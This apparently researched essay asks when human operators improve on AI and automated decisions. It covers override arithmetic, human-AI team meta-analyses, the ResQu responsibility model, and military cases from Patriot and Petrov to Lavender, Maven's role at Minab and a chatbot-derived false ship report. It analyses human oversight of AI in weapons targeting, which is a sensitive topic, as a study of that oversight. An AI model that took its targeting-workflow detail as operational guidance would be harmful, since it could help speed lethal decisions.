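Suppose that one of the 50 errors made by the machine that is right 95% of the time would be a catastrophe, such as driving on when a child is in the road. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and the catastrophe does 100, the machine's errors do 149 units. An operator with $h = 0.6$ prevents 89.4 of these on average but adds 47.5 through needless stops, so the total falls to 107.1. The operator is therefore worth having, even though accuracy drops from 95% to 93.25%. With the other figures unchanged, the operator reduces total harm if the catastrophe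 is more than about 30 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

This example assumes that a wrong override causes, at worst, a needless stop. Suppose instead that 20 of the machine's right decisions each prevent a catastrophe, for instance by braking for a pedestrian, and that the operator can cancel them. With $f = 0.05$, the operator cancels one of the 20 on average, and the total cost rises to 206.1, compared with the machine's 149. The machine is right in 20 of the 21 dangerous cases and wrong in one, so the operator needs a ratio of 20 but has only 12. More harmful errors give dangerous cases more weight, but the operator's ratio must still exceed the machine's odds of being right in those cases.

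In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues accept the case for keeping people involved when they reduce rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. They recommend scoring such systems by the expected cost of each kind of error. The data needed to do this are hard to collect. If a catastrophe threatens once in 1,000 decisions, it takes about 30,000 decisions to observe 30 such cases, and an operator's record on routine decisions may be a poor guide to how they would perform in those 30.

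Costs should also affect how readily an operator intervenes. If the operator thinks the machine is wrong with probability $p$, overriding has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_o}{C_o + C_m}.$$

If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the operator should stop the machine whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 1%. Most of those stops will be unnecessary, so a manager who judges operators by how often their overrides prove right will penalise good operators.

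### Independent errors and private information

Suppose an operator is right with probability $p$, makes errors independently of the machine, and insists on their own answer whenever the two disagree. Then $h = p$ and $f = 1-p$, and the break-even rule reduces to $p > a$, so the operator improves on the machine only if they are more accurate than it is across the whole task.

An operator who is less accurate than the machine can still help by overriding it only when sure. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and the operator about 80%, but in a fifth of cases the operator is sure of the answer and is then right 99% of the time. Overriding only in those cases gives $h = 0.198$ and $f = 0.002$, a ratio of 99, and raises accuracy from 95% to 95.8%.

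This gain depends on the operator and the machine making independent errors. If fog confuses both the camera and the person watching its picture, they will tend to be wrong about the same scenes, and the operator will approve many of the machine's errors. In the extreme case where the operator is wrong whenever the machine is, $h$ is zero and every override does harm. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, compare two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share habits of diagnosis with two who have different expertise. The similar pair may gain nothing from combining their answers, because they tend to disagree where both are unsure. The general point is sound, but the paper is inconsistent about how much shared error is too much. One formula allows more of it as the partners become more accurate, while the accompanying explanation allows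 less.

The machine can also help the operator to be selective by reporting a confidence level that tracks how often it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When confidence was a better guide, people using the AI were more likely to be more accurate than either they or the AI were alone. Each rise of 10 percentage points in the chance that the AI gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one went with about 2 extra percentage points of accuracy over the better of the two alone.

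Independence matters because it usually means that the operator has evidence the machine lacks. Let $D$ be the machine's data, $X$ the correct answer and $J$ the judgement of an operator who sees only $D$. Everything in $J$ comes from $D$ or from chance, so

$$P(X \mid D, J) = P(X \mid D).$$

If the machine already picks the most probable answer given $D$, the operator's opinion is no reason to change it. But real machines don't use their data perfectly, and a person looking at the same picture may recognise something that a learned model has misread. As the model improves, the person will find less in the picture that the model has missed.

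Private information, meaning relevant evidence that only the operator has, can be decisive even against a very good machine. For a single decision, the evidence changes the odds as follows:

$$\text{odds that the machine is wrong} = \frac{1-a}{a}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if wrong})}{P(\text{evidence if right})}.$$

Suppose a grid controller is about to switch on a power line, a decision it gets right 95% of the time. A repair crew phones to say it is still working on the line. If such a call is 200 times more likely when people are there than when they aren't, the odds that the machine is wrong rise from 1 to 19 to about 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%. An operator who instead spends another minute studying the same sensor readings as the machine gains almost no new evidence, so the odds barely change.

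The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Meehl also warned that people find such exceptions too often, which here means that $f$ is too high. People with diabetes who tell an automatic insulin pump about a coming meal, and remote operators who tell a self-driving car that a lane is open, are likewise supplying information that the machine lacks. Their advantage lasts only until engineers give the machine the same information.

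### How much does the operator determine?

An operator may have the final say and still have almost no effect on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this. They use entropy, written $H$, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. If $Y$ is the machine's verdict and $Z$ is the action finally taken, the operator's share in determining the action is

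$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's action once the machine's verdict is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, and 1 if the action is independent of the verdict.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a laboratory task in which 60 students played factory inspectors and judged whether rectangles on a screen were defective. Forty percent were defective, and these tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective rectangles overlapped. A red or green light showed a separate system's verdict. Students gained one point for each right decision, lost one for rejecting a good rectangle, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

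The experiment describes each partner by its sensitivity, the distance between the average readings for defective and good items, in standard deviations. Take an inspector with a low sensitivity of 1 and a system with a high one of 2.3, whose light turns red for 87% of defective items and 13% of good ones. The points are highest if the inspector rejects about 98.1% of items with a red light and accepts about 98.7% of those with a green light, going against the light only when the rectangle is extremely short or long. Knowing the light then leaves about 0.115 bits of uncertainty about the inspector's action, out of about 0.98 bits in total:

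$$\text{Resp}(Z) \approx \frac{0.115}{0.98} \approx 12\%.$$

The students behaved differently, as the table shows.

| Sensitivity of person | Sensitivity of system | Ideal share of the person | Actual share | Best possible joint sensitivity | Actual joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
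| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students who were weak inspectors gave their own judgement nearly four times its ideal weight when working with a strong system, and the pair did worse than the system alone. The student and the system did better together than either could alone when both were strong and had independent information, even though the students again gave the system too little weight.

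In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people hold on to decisions a machine makes better probably because people responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, and because they underrate the machine even after seeing its record. The students' results are consistent with both reasons. This reluctance to defer is the opposite of automation bias, but the same person may show both by rejecting some good advice and accepting some bad advice.

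In Douer and Meyer's model, the operator's ideal share falls as the machine improves relative to the operator. In their main example, the machine has more than twice the operator's sensitivity, and the operator's share is less than 20%. The share can be much larger if the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors differently. When the machine had three times the operator's sensitivity, the operator's share was under 10% if their thresholds for acting were similar, but 40–50% if the thresholds differed more than tenfold. An operator who thinks that harming a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed should therefore overrule even a very accurate targeting system quite often.

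A large share of responsibility doesn't mean that the operator is useful. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The measure is better at identifying operators whose role is nominal. Because the model also leaves out time, it can assign the same share to an operator who must approve each action and one who can only veto it, even if the loop is too fast for a veto to arrive in time. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the model to past events, so that investigators can estimate a person's share from records, but leaves the time needed for a decision to future work.

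### What experiments find on average

The broadest evidence on whether people improve on machines is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. This excluded the many studies that tested only whether AI helps people.

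The experiments produced 370 effects, expressed as Hedges' $g$. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Researchers usually consider a $g$ of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
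| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The most useful result for deciding whether to add an operator is the split by whether the human or the AI was better alone. It matches the pattern in the seven medical studies, and the break-even rule explains part of it, because people must be more selective in their overrides to improve on a more accurate machine. But the rule can't explain the difference between the earlier examples of fake hotel reviews and bird pictures, because the AI was equally accurate on both and people needed the same ratio of about 2.7 to break even. People must have been much better at choosing when to override the AI on bird pictures than on reviews.

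Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed a loss ($g = -0.27$). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or picture, showed a gain ($g = 0.19$), but this gain is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

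These averages are a weak guide to control loops. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same papers and recorded how each experiment worked. All 370 effects came from laboratory or online settings in which people had one task at a time. Only two came from systems that would act unless a person vetoed the action, the arrangement closest to an operator on the loop. In the typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in a single session. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so an average loss doesn't imply a loss in any particular system.

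The baseline is also slightly unfair, because researchers pick the better partner after seeing the scores. When the two are close, the winner's lead is often partly luck. This makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is, but it can hardly explain a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

### Feedback and learning

Berger and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people were told the correct answers as they went along. This feedback could raise $h$ and lower $f$ together, because people would learn which kinds of cases the machine gets wrong.

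Their reanalysis compares the combination with the better partner, using a statistical model that also allows for publication bias.

| Conditions | Estimated $g$ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people had no feedback, and possibly with a gain when they did. That makes sense if people need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. But both intervals for feedback include zero, so the data don't establish that feedback produces a gain over the better partner.

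None of the ten studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about them may explain the difference. One of them appears to be the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and the AI were about equally accurate by design. That makes a joint gain more likely with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

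Operators of real loops would find it harder to learn this way. After each laboratory trial, a participant can compare the AI's answer with the correct one, but a driver who brakes before the car does never finds out whether the car would have braked in time. A good machine also makes few errors for operators to learn from. An operator who makes 100 decisions a day alongside a machine that is right 99.9% of the time sees, on average, one error every ten days. Simulators and replays of recorded incidents could supply more examples, as long as they include the cases in which the machine would have been right.

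### Stronger models and moving tasks

Better AI has not removed the average loss. *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, reports a loss of 0.35, compared with 0.23 in their earlier work. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this doesn't show that the problem is getting worse. Without outlier experiments, the 2026 loss was 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the human checks were small.

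The update hints that it is better to divide a task between people and AI, because combinations that did so came closer to outperforming both partners alone. The 2024 analysis had only four effects from experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to tell. The newer result is one of many comparisons and could be chance, but the reasoning behind it is good. If each partner does the part it is better at, nobody has to guess when to overrule the other.

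In a control loop, an override often begins a period of manual control, so judging it as a single decision can mislead. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future cost of leaving the machine in charge, $J_m$, with the expected cost under the person, $J_p$. In simplified form, a transfer is worthwhile if

$$J_m - J_p > S,$$

where $S$ is the cost of switching. A driver may see correctly that the car is steering badly and still do better to leave it alone for a few seconds, if taking over would mean half a minute of unsteady steering. The model also includes the operator's tendency to intervene, since an alert operator will act earlier than a tired or trusting one.

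In one recent experiment, people considerably improved the performance of a fast loop. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 people watch a robot arm through a webcam and help it stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. A pretrained AI model planned the arm's movements in a loop that ran 15 times a second. In the takeover version, the arm followed the person whenever they moved the controls and the model otherwise. The model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, people steering by hand in 34.5%, and the two together in 77.4%, with people in control about 44% of the time.

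The model typically failed by attempting the wrong task or getting stuck. A person could see this on the screen and had up to 50 seconds to fix it, so they didn't have to correct the arm 15 times a second. They moved the arm to a position from which the model could continue. The person provided direction and the model did much of the fine movement, which is the kind of division that the update to the meta-analysis favours.

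Success also depended on how the system combined the person's commands with the model's. In a simulated version, giving them equal weight produced 44% success, no better than steering by hand, probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's commands. A method that gave the person more control when the commands differed reached 75%.

These results come from a situation that strongly favours human input. A model that fails more than nine times in ten makes few correct decisions that a person could overrule by mistake, and a dropped cup hurts nobody. The results don't show that people could improve a machine that already succeeds 99% of the time. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, with better machines, it might help to tell operators where the AI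 is weak, so that they know in advance which decisions to doubt.

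## What has happened when people had to approve or stop weapons decisions?

In most of the experiments on overriding a machine, participants lost a few points for a bad decision. A weapons operator can kill innocent people by wrongly approving a target, or get people on their own side killed by wrongly refusing one. Armies have put people in this position for decades, so there is a record of real decisions, though much of it is secret.

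The time pressure on these operators comes from two sources, physics and organisation. An incoming missile leaves only as much time as its flight takes. If radar detects it 36 kilometres away and it travels at 600 metres a second, it arrives in a minute, whatever anyone orders. When people have to work through a list of targets, the organisation sets the pace. If $N$ reviewers spend time $T$ on $n$ targets, each target gets

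$$t = \frac{NT}{n}.$$

If ten reviewers split 1,000 targets over eight hours, they have an average of 4.8 minutes for each. Their commanders can raise that to 48 minutes by cutting the list to 100. Pressure from the length of the list can also combine with pressure from events, for instance when a target on the list is about to drive away.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode a person has to approve each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

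The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 in the morning on 23 March 2003. It happened in four steps:

1. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not answering. FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, reported in a 2004 article that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment seemed normal to the aircraft's crew.
2. Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
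3. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the transponder a challenge and got no reply.
4. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and killed both airmen.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news release. The British board of inquiry accepted that the crew had followed their rules but criticised the rules themselves. A minister told Parliament that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too wide and that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working (Hansard, 2004).

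The board also found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Holding fire would have been the better decision, but the crew might have died if they had waited and the target had been a real missile.

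The second shoot-down happened on 2 April, after the army had tightened its procedures. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes a battery that kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire without a further decision. When its computer reported an incoming ballistic missile, headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so this order to prepare allowed the launchers to fire without a separate order to shoot. They destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Central Command concluded that the system had mistaken the jet for a missile, but in Scharre's account the reported missile was a false track and the jet happened to be nearby.

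The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently with success. With so many friendly flights, even a rare classification error matters. If the computer had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. None of the nine was an anti-radiation missile, so a warning of one deserved even more doubt.

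The board traced the problem to an operating style designed for heavy missile attacks, in which the system works largely automatically and operators trust it. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the same failures for the army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are poor at watching an automatic system and stepping in at the right moment, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. Early tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the army had relied on operators to deal with the errors. Later software improved the classification, and the army introduced more demanding courses for some crews. In 2017, Hawley still thought that training relied too heavily on routine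 drills, which teach crews to launch quickly but not to question whether the symbol on the screen is correct.

### Petrov's five minutes

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. They reported four more launches soon afterwards. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. *Army of None* recounts that the Soviet Union was on alert because it had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and feared retaliation.

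Petrov said he decided about five minutes after the first alarm that it was false. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but his superiors needed part of that time to decide on a response. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov said in interviews that he phoned them and reported a malfunction. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

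Petrov knew several things that the computer did not take into account. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had flaws. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, though it was too early for them to do so.

The rule for private information shows how much the number of missiles could matter. Suppose the alarm was equally likely to be true or false before anyone considered the number. Suppose also that half of all false alarms would show five missiles or fewer, but only one real first strike in a hundred would. The odds that the alarm was false then become

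$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.5}{0.01} = 50,$$

or a probability of 98%. These figures are invented, and Petrov himself later said that he had been only about half sure.

Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person can contribute useful judgement within five minutes, but weaker evidence that he prevented a war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted a five-missile attack. We also remember him because he was right. An officer who used the same reasoning could dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

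In November 1979, data from a training exercise made US warning displays show a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert. They could do this because they had other sensors and enough time to check them. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had one minute, no wider air picture and a transponder that seemed to confirm the computer's mistake.

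### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army often bombed them at home.

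One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups did not use women as fighters. According to the officers, the army had approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 10% were wrong. Some of those wrongly identified had the same name as a militant, or a phone that a militant had once used.

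Such a check can improve the list without making it much safer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and five of those 100 are women. A reviewer who removes the five women and approves everyone else lowers the error rate from 10% to about 9.5%. This passes the break-even test because the reviewer overturns no correct decisions, but 95 people remain wrongly on the list.

The army disputed the account, telling the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own restrictions.

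It is widely accepted that the army had such a tool and that analysts used it. The dispute is mainly about whether the independent examination took place. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly agree, but outsiders can't check the 20 seconds or the 10% against records. The army's rules don't show what analysts did in the first weeks of the war. The 10% refers only to whether a marked person belonged to an armed group. It leaves out relatives and neighbours killed in the same strike, so it isn't an estimate of the share of civilians among the dead.

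If the officers are right, the time pressure came from how the army organised the reviews. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 12,300 hours, or about three weeks for 100 analysts. Some attacks depended on the target being at home that night, but the army could have verified his identity days earlier.

### Maven and the school in Minab

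The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps US forces find targets by combining data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports. According to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons in the 2026 war with Iran. The campaign hit 1,000 targets on its first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April (Vision of Humanity, 2026).

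On that first day, 28 February, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The United States has acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It has not published its investigation, so most public information about the decision comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

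Their accounts agree that the central mistake was relying on old data. The school building had once belonged to the base. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes a New York Times analysis that found the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. US officers still used old Defense Intelligence Agency data to create the target coordinates, according to the Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026).

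Some people involved in targeting had reason to doubt the data. An intelligence analyst had written a note that the Minab site was a school, but others missed it, partly because the military's systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the target-development platform also showed users alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

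If that is right, the software produced a useful warning and people overrode it. Surprise may have been a reason to hurry strikes on missile launchers, which can move, but buildings stay where they are. If rechecking a site took an analyst four hours, 100 analysts could have rechecked all 1,000 first-day targets in one working week. The planners could have started with the sites whose data was oldest, or left those sites off the first day's list.

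How much AI contributed is less clear. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reports that Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished review, listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said only that he believed a human had made the final decision. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an account that blames old data and a sped-up process rather than a language model. Anthropic's Claude is one component of Maven, and Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the whole targeting system.

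The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's official databases. More flags would not have helped at Minab if commanders had bypassed them too. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing targets before anyone authorises a strike. This addresses the weakness at Minab more directly, provided commanders can't skip those procedures too.

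The outer loop, in which the military learns from a strike like this one, has run far more slowly than the strikes themselves. Cohen's sources say that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used the information in them. The sources also say that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and took longer because the failures went back years.

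### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because false intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the error, which one source thought had almost started a war.

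The machine in this case helped to produce a report that the operation's planners treated as evidence, but it did not control any weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of a similar danger in nuclear decisions, where AI used anywhere in the supply of information can give leaders false confidence. A commander may keep full authority over the final decision without knowing that an earlier step depended on a chatbot.

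Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the public account doesn't show how the analyst used the chatbot, whether the chatbot invented the claim, or how officials discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from.

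Somebody stopped the operation. A ship moves slowly and a boarding takes time to prepare, so officials had a chance to look again. They would not have had that chance if software had sent an attack order as soon as the report arrived.

### Applying the four conditions

The table checks each incident against the four conditions for useful input. The Lavender row follows the officers' account, which the army disputes.

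| Incident | In time? | Understood the situation? | Had something to add? | Input used correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Yes, within about a minute | No, the crew lacked the wider air picture | Very little beyond the transponder check | Yes, the battery fired as ordered |
| F/A-18 | Yes | No, the order did not allow for automatic mode | Unclear | No, "ready" led to a launch |
| Lavender | Yes, after about 20 seconds | Barely | Potentially, but reviewers mostly checked for sex | Yes |
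| Minab | Yes, there was time before the strike | An analyst did, but apparently not those who approved it | Yes, the analyst's note | No, the note did not reach the decision |
| Chinese ship | Yes, but only just | The analyst did not, but someone later did | Yes, though nobody has said what | Yes, the operation stopped |
| Petrov | Yes, after about five minutes | Partly | Yes, knowledge of how a first strike would look | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

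No correct order arrived too late in any of the six cases. This is partly because armies tend to let a weapon fire by itself when nobody could respond in time, so those situations never involve an approval. When people do have to approve, a lack of time seems to cause harm before they give the order, by stopping them from finding out what the machine has missed.

### Does speed make approval nominal?

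Critics of military AI argue that a person who approves targets at the machine's pace decides very little. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes a US ambition to sort 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University found that one US Army corps could run its targeting with about 20 people using Maven. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

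*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) draws on the history of air defence to argue more broadly that operators often don't understand how the system works, don't know what is happening around it, and don't have time to deliberate. The Patriot crew fits this description well. However, Bode and Watts chose to study accidents, so their cases can't show how often operators correctly held fire.

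Some soldiers make the opposing case. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The soldiers fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but still wants a person to decide, because close combat requires inferring intent from context, such as whether a figure in a window is hanging out washing or preparing to shoot.

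Some figures support Ramos. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. At 60% accuracy, an operator improves the results by being just over 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong identification as a right one. But those figures are two years old, and the claim that AI can never judge intent becomes harder to defend as models improve. The figures also measure object recognition, which is a different task from noticing that a database entry is ten years out of date.

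Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as structured airspace. Yet Patriot misclassified two friendly aircraft in airspace its own side controlled. People don't reliably correct a machine's mistakes there either. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

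Supporters of Maven say that AI improves human decisions. NDTV quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that it "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven's targeting reduced harm or became more accurate. A rise in deaths doesn't show that AI caused it, since the number and kind of strikes also affect the death toll. But showing that Maven made targeting more accurate would require figures on wrongful strikes, and the Pentagon has not published its findings even on Minab.

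Ramos recommends that software flag contradictions and a person decide, which is close to the arrangement commanders reportedly had before that strike. They had warnings, the authority to wait and a target that could not move. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes limiting that discretion by requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. This rule could not have saved the school, because it takes effect only after such harm has occurred. The school might have been saved by a rule that kept any site with expired intelligence off the strike list until someone had rechecked it.

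## Which kinds of human input work?

In most of those weapons cases, people had to accept or refuse a machine's proposal. An operator can also answer a specific question, report an event the sensors haven't picked up yet, set the limits the machine works within, or stop it. Some of these jobs suit people much better than approving a stream of decisions.

### Answering a car's questions

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and employs remote assistance agents to help them. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how a request works:

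1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, and sends a question.
2. An agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
3. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed, or proposes a path.
4. The car's software compares the advice with its own sensor data, then follows or rejects it.

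The car keeps driving or waiting while an agent considers its question. In a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published, Waymo writes that the software settles most questions itself before an agent replies. It also mentions a car that held back from an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

Agents wait in a pool and take the next question from any car, rather than watching particular cars. This avoids the long, uneventful watch that made Mackworth's subjects miss signals. However, for each question they have only a few seconds to understand a street they weren't looking at before.

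Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The median one-way signal delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter, so most of the delay comes from the person reading and answering. A car moving at 10 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in 150 milliseconds and 50 metres in five seconds.

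This is far too slow to avoid a collision, and Waymo doesn't use agents for that. In January 2026, one of its cars braked by itself before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. According to its letter to Markey, they can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Network delay matters much more when the operator is steering. At 10 miles an hour, a car moves 1.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds.

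### What the companies won't disclose

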